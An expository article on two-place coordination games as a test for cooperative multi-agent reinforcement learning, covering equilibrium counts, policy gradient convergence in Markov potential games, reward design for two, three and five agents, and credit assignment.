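# Coordination games as a test of cooperative multi-agent learning

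## What a coordination game is and why learners are tested on it

In a coordination game, several decision-makers do best when their choices match, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field use small coordination games to test whether programs that gain and lose together can find the best way of acting together. Zhang, Ren and Li built one such game for two learners in *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021), and Chen, Zhang and Doan extended it to three and five learners in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022).

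### Two agents and two places

Suppose two agents, each a program that makes its own decisions, must choose between two places, 0 and 1. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both choose 0, each receives a reward of 2. If both choose 1, each receives 1, and if they choose different places, they get nothing. This is a game with a shared reward because both agents always receive the same amount. An agent's choice is its action, and the rule it uses to choose is its policy. A policy can be fixed, such as "always go to 0", or random, such as "go to 0 with probability one third".

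Both agents should go to 0, but suppose both have settled into going to 1. If either agent switches to 0 alone, it finds nobody there, and the reward drops from 1 to nothing. Switching raises the reward only if both switch at once, and neither agent controls the other's policy. Game theorists call a set of policies a Nash equilibrium if no single agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Meeting at 0 and meeting at 1 are both Nash equilibria, although meeting at 1 gives half the reward.

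In a third equilibrium, each agent goes to 0 with probability 1/3. An agent then earns 2/3 on average whether it goes to 0 (1/3 × 2) or to 1 (2/3 × 1), so neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium is worse than either of the other two because the agents miss each other four times out of nine. It is also fragile. If one agent becomes slightly more likely to go to 0, the other's best reply is to go to 0 every time.

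In any game with a shared reward and finitely many actions, a joint action that earns the highest reward is an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it. But the game may also have equilibria that are far from the best outcome. A single planner controlling both agents would avoid these by comparing the four combinations of actions and picking the one with the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating separate learners as if they were that planner. The planner's view preserves the optimal value, but it leaves out which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

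### Adding time

Reinforcement learning mostly concerns sequences of decisions, so Zhang and colleagues' game lasts multiple time steps. The general model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each time step, the agents observe the current state of the environment and act simultaneously. The rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and these actions.

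In the coordination game, an agent's local state is the place it occupies, and the global state is the list of all agents' local states. An action is an attempt to be in 0 or 1 at the next step, but transition noise occasionally puts the agent in the other place. A policy gives the probability of each action in every global state. The agents use independent policies, meaning that they all see the same global state but each draws its action separately.

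Each agent now tries to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less, instead of a single reward. The reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 20, and a reward of 2 at every step gives 40. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends at each step.

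The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over with "return" in place of "reward", but there are now many more equilibria. Zhang and colleagues counted 13 strict ones in their two-agent game, with differing total rewards. An equilibrium is strict if any change by one agent alone lowers that agent's return. There are so many because the agents can agree on 0 from some global states and on 1 from others. Two agents have four global states, which allows 16 such agreements. A calculation from the published rules, with transition noise of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, shows that 13 of the 16 are strict equilibria.

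The other three fail because an agent stuck at 1 can profit by moving away. In all three, agents that are together stay where they are, whether at 0 or at 1, but at least one of the two split states leads both of them to 0. An agent at 1 can move to create that split. It loses the reward of 1 for a single step, and both agents then settle at 0, where they are better off. In the 13 that survive, neither agent can profit by moving alone.

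### Why separate learners can climb the wrong hill

Zhang and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, place the game in a larger family called Markov potential games. Each of these games has a potential Φ, a single function of all the agents' policies. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the change in that agent's return equals the change in Φ, from any starting state. Φ must also be a discounted sum, over time, of some function of the state and the actions. This condition is demanding when the agents have different rewards, and Zhang and colleagues call it "rather strong and difficult to verify". When the agents share a reward, the condition always holds, because the common return can serve as Φ.

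This matters for policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. In a general Markov game, several agents doing this at once may never settle, because each agent's update changes which policies are best for the others. In a potential game, the agents' updates all follow the gradient of one shared function. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agents' policies then approach a Nash equilibrium, provided the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and every global state has a nonzero chance of occurring.

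They did not prove that this equilibrium is the best one, and it need not be. A single learner that adjusts the probabilities of joint actions can provably reach the global optimum, but separate learners are only guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The same paper shows that strict equilibria are exactly the strict local peaks of Φ, so learners that start near a low peak climb it and stop. An equilibrium in which every action keeps some probability, like the one-third mixture above, is a saddle point, so some small change from it increases Φ.

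The main reason to accept the weaker guarantee is that separate learning scales better with the number of agents. For a given number of states, the bound on the number of learning steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts when they learn separately, and with the product of those counts when one learner handles all the agents. Five agents with two actions each have only 10 individual actions but 32 joint ones.

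### What makes the game useful as a test

A bad result in a coordination game is easy to interpret because no agent ever gains at another's expense. Learners that settle for the lower reward have failed to agree on the higher one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, and two learners that end up there may have learned well.

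The best policy can also be found without search. Each agent's next local state depends only on its own latest action and chance, so always aiming for 0 is optimal from every global state. An experimenter can therefore express any learner's return as a fraction of the best attainable return.

Returns are just as easy to compute. The return of any fixed set of policies can be found by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per global state, so it doesn't have to be estimated from simulated play. Two agents have 4 global states and five agents have 32. Both papers used this method to give the learners exact gradients in their experiments on the game, so unlucky samples cannot explain a poor outcome. Albrecht and colleagues recommend small one-shot games for similar reasons. Experimenters can compare what the agents learned with an exact solution and inspect the learning process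 by hand. They note that computing exact equilibria is usually infeasible in larger environments.

Coordination games are a useful test because their equilibria differ in quality, so a learner can converge perfectly and still do badly. If all the equilibria were equally good, it would be enough to check that learning had converged. Chen and colleagues make this point about potential games generally. They call the Nash solution concept "inadequate" where high total reward is the aim, and they measure the quality of the equilibrium as well as the distance from one.

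The test is clean, but it isolates only one difficulty among many. Every agent sees the whole global state, rewards arrive constantly, and good play requires no long plan. Albrecht and colleagues list partial observability, sparse rewards and large state and action spaces among the things that bigger environments are meant to test. They also discuss credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned a common reward, which is hard when agents have many ways to be useful or idle but much easier when they have only two places to choose from.

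### From matrix games to Markov games

This line of work goes back to the 1990s. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) begins with a one-shot game of the kind described above. Two agents each choose between two actions and receive a payoff of x or y if they match, depending on the action, and nothing if they don't. When x is greater than y, both agreements are equilibria but only one is optimal. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When both agreements had a payoff of 10, the agents quickly learned to coordinate and reached each agreement in about half of the trials. Letting them observe each other's actions helped only slightly.

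Harder games gave worse results. In one, each agent had three actions. Two agreements paid 10 and a third paid 2, but the agents incurred a penalty if they aimed for different agreements that paid 10. When the penalty was large, early random play made the actions that could earn 10 look bad, and the agents were almost certain to settle for 2. Claus and Boutilier concluded that learners in such games reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

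Their Climbing game has the same kind of trap. The best agreement yields 11, but a mismatch can yield −30. If the partner chooses at random, the action needed for the 11 averages about −6, while the row player's safest action averages nearly 4. Albrecht and colleagues ran a modern policy gradient method with a centralized value estimate on this game, and it settled on an agreement worth 7. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this kind of failure relative overgeneralization. It arises when one equilibrium "shadows" another, meaning that an agent that departs alone from the shadowed equilibrium can get less than the worst result of departing alone from the other.

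The one-shot game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has no such trap. If one agent departs from either agreement, the reward is 0. Against a partner choosing at random, going to place 0 earns 1 on average and going to place 1 earns 0.5, so early random play pushes the agents towards the better place. The game is therefore a mild test. A learner that passes may still fail in games with large penalties for missed coordination, but such penalties can't explain a failure here.

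Researchers still test new algorithms on small matrix games. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one with equilibria worth 5, 10 and 20. Two established policy gradient methods for teams, MAPPO and HAPPO, converged on the equilibrium worth 5, because any agent that changed its action alone lowered the reward. The paper's own method reached the equilibrium worth 20 even when it started out favouring the worst one. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), QMIX and VDN, which build a team's value estimate from one estimate per agent, solved the easiest of three matrices. They settled on inferior joint actions when mismatches carried negative rewards.

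*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, an early paper that builds on Claus and Boutilier's work, describes a gradient method for teams of agents that share a reward but have incomplete and differing views of the world. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues added a coordination game with changing states, small enough to analyse completely, to illustrate their theorems about gradient learning.

Their motivation came from economics, where a network such as a messaging service is worth more to each user when others have joined it. Their game has two networks of different quality. At every step, each agent sees who is on each network and chooses which one to join. The better network is worth nothing to an agent that joins it alone, so two agents can stay on the worse one indefinitely even though both would gain from moving together.

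Chen and colleagues ran this game a year later with two, three and five agents. They kept the two local states and the shared reward, but added more reward levels because larger groups can partly agree. The reward encourages agents to gather in the same local state and, for a given size of the larger group, is higher if that group is in state 0.

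## Defining the local states and how they change

Chen and colleagues' version of the game has N agents. Each has a local state, 0 or 1, and can choose between two actions, also 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' two-agent version follows the same rules under different labels. A program for the game needs five steps:

1. Draw each agent's first local state with a fair coin, so that all 2^N global states are equally likely.
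2. Pay every agent the reward for the current global state.
3. Show every agent the whole global state, and let each draw an action from its own policy.
4. Move each agent to the local state its action names with probability 1 − ε, and to the other one with probability ε. Draw this noise separately for each agent.
5. Go back to step 2, and give each new reward 0.95 times the weight of the one before it.

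Both papers set ε to 0.1, and the game has no final step. A policy is a table with one row per global state. With two agents, each agent's table has four rows, and each row needs only one number, the probability of aiming for 0.

The reward depends on the agents' current states, so their choices affect it only from the next step on. The first reward is determined by chance and averages 0.75 in the two-agent game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Basing the reward on the next global state instead drops this first reward and divides the rest of the return by 0.95. This preserves the ranking of all policies, so the equilibria stay the same, but the returns no longer match the published ones exactly.

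In symbols, the probability of moving from global state s to global state s′ when the agents take the joint action a is

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | a₁) × P(s′₂ | a₂) × … × P(s′_N | a_N),

where each factor is 1 − ε if the agent lands where it aimed and ε if it doesn't. For two agents and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows. The first number in each pair belongs to agent 1.

| Actions | Next state (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
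|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| (0,1) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (1,0) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| (1,1) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

### The state as a public signal

The current state s appears only on the left of the formula, so two agents in (1,1) have the same chance of being in (0,0) at the next step as two agents who are already there. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this property "state-independent transitions". The current state determines the reward the agents are about to collect and has no physical effect after that.

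The global state can still matter a great deal because every agent sees it. If agent 2 aims for 0 after some global states and for 1 after others, agent 1 benefits from reading the state and following agent 2. If agent 2 ignores the state, agent 1 has no reason to look at it either. The state therefore works like a public signal whose meaning depends on how the agents habitually respond to it. The first state is a set of coin tosses and carries no information about anyone's behaviour. Later states are noisy records of the previous actions. An agent sees where its partner landed, and nine times out of ten that is where the partner aimed.

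*Gradient play in stochastic games* contains another game in which the state is purely a signal. Two agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma whose rewards don't depend on the state. The state has two values and indicates, with error probability ε, whether both agents cooperated at the previous step. Always betraying is a strict equilibrium. If the agents are patient and the signal is accurate enough, cooperating when the state indicates that both cooperated and betraying otherwise is also a strict equilibrium.

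Zhang and colleagues started gradient learners near the cooperative equilibrium, with each agent cooperating at least 60% of the time after a good signal. About 48% of runs converged to that equilibrium when the signal was wrong 10% of the time, and about 77% did when it was wrong 1% of the time. The signal makes a better outcome possible in that game. In the coordination game, always aiming for 0 is already optimal, so the signal instead adds many other conventions that the agents can settle on.

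### One agreement problem for each global state

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) describes a standard way to analyse a Markov game, which is to split it into one-shot games. Each global state has a matrix that gives the expected return of every joint action, assuming that all agents follow the equilibrium from the next step on. The equilibrium policies of the whole game are then a collection of equilibria, one from each matrix.

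In the coordination game, the future depends only on the actions, so the matrices for two global states differ only by a constant, which is the difference between the rewards already due. The agents therefore face the same choice in every global state, but they can solve it differently each time.

The problems are still linked, because what the agents do after they reach a state affects the value of getting there. The table below gives the matrix entries for three policies, before discounting and without an amount common to each row.

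| Policy from the next step on | Both aim for 0 | One aims for each | Both aim for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aim for the same place | 1.63 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Stay if together, aim for 1 after a split | 4.20 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Stay if together, aim for 0 after a split | 4.77 | 3.15 | 1.43 |

The first row is the original game, with its rewards of 2, 0 and 1 altered by the noise. Both agreements are equilibria in the first two rows. In the third row, an agent whose partner aims for 1 gets 3.15 by aiming for 0 and only 1.43 by also aiming for 1. Aiming for 0 is now the better choice whatever the partner does. Under the policy in that row, both agents aim for 1 after (1,1), so the policy cannot be an equilibrium.

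### Checking the sixteen agreements

The 16 candidates are the policies in which two agents always pick the same action. To find which are strict equilibria, it is enough to check one-step deviations, in which one agent changes its action in one global state and then returns to the policy. This works because an agent whose partner's policy is fixed faces a single-agent problem, where a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it. Zhang and colleagues use a test of this kind, in which the alternative action must be strictly worse in every global state.

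The calculation needs one quantity, g. This is how much higher the return from a global state is if both agents aim for 0 there than if both aim for 1, with the policy unchanged afterwards. The two split states, (0,1) and (1,0), are equally likely either way. Aiming for 0 raises the probability of (0,0) from 0.01 to 0.81 and lowers that of (1,1) by the same amount. So

g = 0.95 × 0.8 × [V(0,0) − V(1,1)],

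where V is the return from a global state. The difference in brackets depends on what the policy tells agents that are together to do:

- If they stay where they are, the difference is 1 + g, which gives g = 0.76/0.24 ≈ 3.17.
- If they aim for the same place from both (0,0) and (1,1), the difference is 1, and g = 0.76.
- If they swap, aiming for 1 after (0,0) and for 0 after (1,1), the difference is 1 − g, and g = 0.76/1.76 ≈ 0.43.

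Suppose the policy tells both agents to aim for 1, and one of them aims for 0 instead. The expected reward at the next step falls by 0.56, from 0.83 to 0.27, but the agents may become more likely to land in a global state after which both aim for 0. The gain is this increase in probability times g, and the deviation is worthwhile if the gain exceeds 0.56. Deviating from an instruction to aim for 0 reduces the expected reward by 1.36, while the gain is never above 0.55, so only the instructions to aim for 1 need a closer look.

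| When together, the agents | After a split, they aim for | Policies | Largest gain from aiming for 0 alone | Strict equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 1 both times | 1 | 0.08 × 3.17 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Stay where they are | 0 after one split, 1 after the other | 2 | 0.80 × 3.17 = 2.53 | No |
| Stay where they are | 0 both times | 1 | 0.72 × 3.17 = 2.28 | No |
| Aim for 1 | 1 both times | 1 | 0 | Yes |
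| Aim for 1 | 0 after one split, 1 after the other | 2 | 0.72 × 0.76 = 0.55 | Yes |
| Aim for 1 | 0 both times | 1 | 0.64 × 0.76 = 0.49 | Yes |
| Aim for 0 | Anything | 4 | At most 0.06 | Yes |
| Swap places | Anything | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Thirteen of the 16 agreements are strict equilibria. Zhang and colleagues also found 13 when they searched all 256 deterministic policies, including those that send the two agents to different places, so none of the other 240 policies is a strict equilibrium.

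In the three failures, an agent at 1 gains by creating a split that leads both agents to 0. When both splits lead to 0, following the policy from (1,1) has a value of 28.2, and an agent that aims for 0 once raises this to 29.8. The agent can lead its partner out of the worse place because the partner responds to the state. Once the agent always aims for 0 after (1,1), its partner's best reply is to do the same, and the two have reached the optimal policy.

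If only one of the splits leads to 0, only one agent can move the pair to 0. Suppose that split is (0,1). Agent 1 creates it by moving to 0 while agent 2 stays at 1. If agent 2 moves instead, it creates (1,0), from which both agents return to 1, so agent 2 loses 0.56 and gains nothing.

Policies under which agents aim for 1 whenever they are together may also send them to 0 after a split. These policies survive because agents that reach 0 leave at the next step, which reduces the gain from luring a partner there. Two of them survive only narrowly, with a gain of 0.547 against a loss of 0.56. Under the swapping policies, agents that are together keep moving between the better and the worse place, and neither can gain by stopping alone.

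Because these margins are narrow, the count depends on the discount factor. With ε kept at 0.1, all 16 agreements are strict equilibria if the discount factor is below about 0.51, since impatient agents won't give up a reward now for a better meeting place later. Above about 0.97, the two agreements that only narrowly qualified fail too, leaving 11. The amount of noise also affects the calculation, so 13 is a good check on a new implementation with the published settings, but not a general property of coordination games.

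### Moves that depend on the current position

In many cooperative tasks, an agent can't reach every location in one step. Zhang and colleagues also built a larger coordination game in which two agents move one square at a time on a 3×3 grid and earn a reward only by meeting in one of two opposite corners. The state in this game is still a signal, but it also determines which squares the agents can reach next and how long it will take them to meet.

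Good play is harder to define when the result of a move depends on the agent's current state. In the game with memoryless moves, always aiming for 0 is optimal for any discount factor. Suppose instead that an agent can stay put without error, but that an attempt to change places succeeds only half the time. Two agents at 1 must then risk spending some steps apart to reach 0. The attempt is well worth it with a discount factor of 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.3, however, staying at 1 is worth 1.43 and trying to move to 0 together is worth about 1.39, so even a planner controlling both agents would keep them at 1. A learner that stays at 1 might therefore have failed to agree, or might have correctly decided that moving isn't worth the risk. The memoryless rule removes this ambiguity, which is a strong reason to use it in a test of agreement.

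### What the agents can see

Letting each agent see the global state is also a choice. If each agent saw only its own local state, the game would become a decentralised Markov decision process. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines this as a shared-reward problem in which the agents could recover the full state by pooling their observations. It is a special case of the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which even the pooled observations may leave the state uncertain. Solving a Dec-POMDP can take more than exponential time in the worst case, even with two agents and a fixed number of steps. A Dec-POMDP can be reduced to a single-agent problem, but Garrido-Merchán points out that the reduction requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities. Learners usually don't know these, so the reduction is mainly useful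 for planning.

The coordination game stays easy even if agents see only their own local states, because they can reach the optimum by always aiming for 0, which requires no information. The restriction does change the set of conventions. An agent whose action depends only on its own local state has four deterministic policies: always 0, always 1, stay and switch. Its partner can no longer react to it, so its best policy depends only on how often the partner is in 0. A partner that stays or switches is in 0 half the time, and the best reply is to always aim for 0. This leaves two deterministic equilibria, always 0 and always 1, instead of 13.

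Restricting what agents can see therefore removes many of the inferior conventions, but it also stops an agent stuck in state 1 from leading its partner to state 0, because the partner can't see it move. A designer who wants this restriction must also keep the latest reward out of the policy's inputs, since the reward can reveal the partner's state. In the two-agent game, an agent in state 0 knows that its partner is also in 0 if it receives 2, and that its partner is in 1 if it receives nothing.

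Seeing only part of the state causes more trouble when an agent's best action depends on what the others know. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the coordination game alongside the Aloha task, in which ten islands have messages to send and each sees only its own backlog. A message that gets through adds 0.1 to everyone's reward, and a collision between neighbours subtracts 10. No fixed action is good for every island at every step, so hiding the other islands' backlogs makes a good policy harder to find.

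The same paper considers agents that see more than the global state. In its most connected design, the agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees the actions already chosen at that step. With two agents, this nearly eliminates the problem of agreeing. If agent 2 has learned to match whatever agent 1 picks, then agent 1 in effect chooses the meeting place for both, and it should pick 0.

Always aiming for 1 can still be an equilibrium. Agent 2's policy may be to aim for 1 even after seeing agent 1 choose 0, and if agent 1 never chooses 0, nothing corrects that policy. To prove that gradient learning reaches the optimum in this design, Chen and Zhang therefore need the extra condition that every combination of global state and earlier actions keeps occurring. This condition can fail during learning, when agents stop trying some of their actions.

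### More than two local states

A third local state would give the agents a third way to agree after every global state. Two agents would have 9 global states instead of 4, and the number of policies in which they always pick the same action would rise from 16 to 3⁹ = 19,683. Many of these might fail the one-step test, but there would be too many to check by hand. The designer would also have to decide which state an agent ends up in when its move goes wrong, since there would no longer be only one possibility, as there is with two local states.

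Adding a third local state would also slow early learning. Two agents choosing at random meet half the time with two local states and a third of the time with three. Mismatches earn no reward, so if the reward for meeting at the third place is at most 1, the best place still has the highest average reward against a random partner. However, its lead over the place with a reward of 1 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33.

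## Choosing the reward levels

In the two-agent game described so far, meeting at 0 earns a reward of 2 and meeting at 1 earns a reward of 1. These rewards determine both how much the agents lose by meeting at 1 instead of 0 and how easily they end up at 1. With only two agents and no reward for a mismatch, a designer can't change one without changing the other.

Suppose the partner ignores the global state and lands in 0 with probability q. An agent's move then affects only the next reward, because nothing the partner does later depends on it. If meeting at 0 pays a and meeting at 1 pays b, landing in 0 earns aq on average and landing in 1 earns b(1 − q). These are equal at the tipping point,

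q* = b / (a + b).

The agent should aim for 0 if q is above q* and for 1 if q is below it. Transition noise changes how often the partner must aim for 0 to land there with probability q*, but it does not change q* itself.

With rewards of 2 and 1, q* is 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium described earlier. With rewards of 10 and 1, the worse agreement is worth only a tenth as much as the better one, but q* drops to 0.09, so the agent favors 0 even if its partner plays 0 only one time in ten. With 10 and 9, q* is 0.47, but agents that settle for 1 lose only a tenth of the reward. Agents therefore settle easily on the worse agreement only when its reward is close to that of the better one. This link is weaker in larger groups, because the designer can also set the reward for partial agreement.

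### The published rewards and a mismatch

Chen and colleagues used rewards of 3 and 2 for full agreement and added a lower level for some partial agreements. Their pseudocode gives these rewards:

| Agents in state 0 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | 3 |
| 5 | – | – | 3 |

With two or three agents, the reward is 3 or 2 only if all of them are in the same state. With five agents, four in the same state are enough. For any closer split, the reward is 1 if more agents are in state 1, and 0 otherwise.

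The paper's prose describes a different rule, given earlier, under which a majority of a given size always earns more in state 0 than in state 1. The pseudocode follows this rule for large majorities but reverses it for narrow ones. For example, three agents earn nothing when two of them are in state 0, but earn 1 when two are in state 1. Chen and Zhang printed the same pseudocode in 2023. The two-agent game is the same under both rules because its only close split is a tie.

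The prose probably states what the authors intended, and the pseudocode is probably closer to the program they ran, but neither paper confirms this. Someone repeating the three-agent experiment could use the returns as a clue. With the published noise and discount factor, three agents that always aim for 1 earn 77% of the best attainable return under the pseudocode and 62% under the prose.

The right change to the pseudocode is to reverse the comparison, so that a narrow majority in state 0 gets a reward of 1. Swapping the two reward values instead would also give a reward of 1 for a tie, which would lower the two-agent tipping point from 0.40 to 0.33.

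### The tipping point with three and five agents

The reversal looks minor, but it changes the three-agent game considerably. Suppose again that the other agents ignore the state and that each lands in 0 with probability q. Under the pseudocode, the third agent faces these possibilities:

| Where the other two land | Probability | Reward if the agent lands in 0 | Reward if it lands in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
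| Both in 0 | q² | 3 | 0 |
| One in each | 2q(1 − q) | 0 | 1 |
| Both in 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 | 2 |

The average advantage of landing in 0 is

3q² − 2q(1 − q) − (1 − q)² = 4q² − 1.

This is zero at q = 1/2, where agents start if they choose at random. Under the prose rule, the advantage is 6q − 2q² − 2, which is zero at q = about 0.38 and 0.5 at q = 1/2.

For five agents, the same calculation sums over the possible positions of the other four. The advantage is q(1 − q)(14q² + 2q − 4) under the pseudocode and q(1 − q)(22q − 6q² − 8) under the prose. The tipping points are:

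| Rule | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Prose | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

With three agents choosing at random, the pseudocode's rewards give an agent no average advantage for choosing 0, the better place. That advantage is a quarter of the sum of two differences. The first is the reward when all three choose 0 minus the reward when all three choose 1, which is 3 − 2 = 1. The second is the reward when two choose 0 minus the reward when two choose 1, which is 0 − 1 = −1 under the pseudocode and +1 under the prose.

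Three agents that choose uniformly at random are at a Nash equilibrium, because none can gain by changing its policy alone. They average a reward of 1 per step, compared with 2.22 if all three always aim for 0 with noise of 0.1. Exact policy gradients are zero at this equilibrium, so learners that follow them from equal probabilities never change their policies.

This affects one of Chen and colleagues' theorems. To bound the number of learning steps, they start every agent with equal action probabilities and add a log barrier, a term that penalises policies for making any action very unlikely. The log barrier's gradient is also zero at equal probabilities, so learners set up as the theorem specifies would stay at 46% of the best return in this game. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only a small Nash gap and the gap is already zero. The experiments used random starting parameters,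 which avoids the problem.

However, random starts don't make the two rules equivalent. If the other two agents land in 0 with different probabilities x and y, the advantage under the pseudocode becomes 4xy − 1. When x is 0.6 and y is 0.4, their average is one half but their product is 0.24, so the advantage is negative and the third agent should aim for 1. If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first push is towards 0 about 40% of the time under the pseudocode and 73% of the time under the prose. A paper reporting results on the three-agent game should therefore list the rewards it used for all four possible counts.

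### How a penalty drives learners away from the best action

Claus and Boutilier's Climbing game, mentioned earlier, has a stronger version of this problem. Its full reward table is:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, C is the only action with a positive average reward for either agent. Both learn to prefer C, and the reward settles at 5. Agent 2 can then get 6 by switching to B, after which agent 1 can get 7 by also switching to B. The reward stops rising there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30.

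At each step in this sequence, both agents choose well given what the other is doing, and the reward rises from 5 to 6 to 7. But the value of A depends on how often the partner chooses it, and both agents stop choosing it early on. As each agent tries A less often, the other earns less on average from choosing it.

The size of the penalty determines how confident an agent must be that the other will choose A before A is worthwhile. Suppose agent 2 chooses A with probability x and B otherwise. Agent 1 should choose A only if x is above 0.77. This threshold would be 0.39 without the penalty and 0.91 with a penalty of 100. If agent 2 chooses between A and C instead, the threshold falls to 0.31 because a mismatch then incurs no penalty.

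A penalty for mismatches doesn't have this effect in the coordination game with two agents and two places. With rewards of 3 and 2 and a penalty of k for landing apart, the tipping point is (2 + k)/(5 + 2k), which rises from 0.40 as k grows but always stays below 0.50. When the partner chooses at random, both choices are equally likely to incur the penalty, so landing in 0 keeps its advantage of 0.5 for any k. To reproduce the Climbing game's trap, the designer needs to make trying for the best agreement riskier than the alternative. A third action or a third agent can do this. The pseudocode's three-agent rewards already do it slightly, because a failed attempt to gather at 0 earns a smaller reward than a failed attempt to gather at 1.

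### Paying for partial agreement

With five agents, the designer must choose six rewards, one for each possible number of agents in state 0. The table compares several designs that all give a reward of 3 when everyone is in state 0 and 2 when everyone is in state 1. The last column gives the average advantage of ending up in state 0 when the other four agents choose at random.

| Design | Reward with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 agents in state 0 | Tipping point | Advantage of 0 at the start |
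|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity only | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Four of five are enough | 2, 2, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Published pseudocode | 2, 2, 1, 0, 3, 3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Published prose | 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Average over pairs | 2, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Unanimity with a near-miss penalty | 2, 0, 0, 0, −1, 3 | 0.56 | −0.13 |

Requiring unanimity is the simplest design, but only 2 of the 32 global states give any reward. An agent's own move matters only if the other four are in the same place, so learning favours 0 only weakly at the start. Without transition noise, this design also creates equilibria with no reward. If two agents always go to 0 and three to 1, no agent can produce unanimity by switching alone.

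Accepting four out of five removes these dead ends and makes the early push four times stronger. But if four agents reliably land in 0, the fifth can do anything without changing the reward. With noise, the fifth agent is useful because it can make up for another that lands in the wrong place.

In the design that averages over pairs, each pair contributes 3 if both agents are in 0, 2 if both are in 1, and nothing if they differ. The shared reward is the average over all ten pairs. Each agent in effect plays the two-agent game with every other agent at once, so the tipping point stays at 0.40 however many agents take part. This design is the best choice here for an experiment on group size, because in the others the difficulty of agreeing changes with the number of agents. However, it tests a weaker form of coordination, since a group that never fully agrees can still earn a fair amount of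 reward.

The near-miss penalty is the only design in the table that pushes random agents towards the worse place. It can test whether a learner can overcome early bad experience, but the penalty must be small. With noise of 0.1, when five agents all aim for 0, exactly four end up there about a third of the time. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.8, always aiming for 1 earns more than always aiming for 0. An experimenter who had not recomputed the optimum would then record learners that correctly choose 1 as failures.

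### Who earned the shared reward?

Every agent receives the same reward, so an agent can't tell from it whose move helped. For example, if two agents are in place 0 and one is in place 1, the pseudocode gives all three a reward of 0. The reward would have been 3 if the agent in place 1 had landed in place 0, and 1 if one of the agents in place 0 had landed in place 1. Each agent could therefore have raised the reward by being in the other place, including the two already in the better place. Under the prose rule, the same position gives a reward of 1. The agent in place 1 could have raised it to 3 by landing in place 0, and either of the others would have lowered it to 0 by leaving. The prose rule therefore gives each agent a reason to move to the better place or stay there.

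Exact gradients handle this kind of credit assignment because, in Chen and colleagues' update, the value of each agent's action is an average over everything the other agents might do. Learners that work from samples have to estimate that average, and the reward design affects how long this takes. Suppose five agents land at random and one of them compares its average reward in 0 with its average reward in 1. For the true difference to equal two standard errors, it needs about 1,560 reward samples if only unanimity is rewarded, about 1,210 under the pseudocode and about 80 if the reward averages over pairs. These counts ignore any effect on later rewards, but they suggest that learning from sampled gradients can be very slow under a reward design that looks reasonable with exact ones.

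One remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the shared reward minus what the group would have received had that agent been in some default place. This preserves the equilibria in a one-shot game, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. It can alter them in the coordination game, however, because an agent's current position affects where its partners go next, and therefore the amounts subtracted later. It is safer to keep the shared return as the objective and use this difference only to reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

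Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, use the core to assign credit. The core is the set of ways to divide a coalition's earnings that give every subgroup at least what it could earn by itself. In the two-agent game, a pair that meets at 0 earns 3, and an agent without a partner earns nothing. Every division of the 3 into two non-negative parts is therefore in the core, so choosing one requires a further principle, such as equal treatment.

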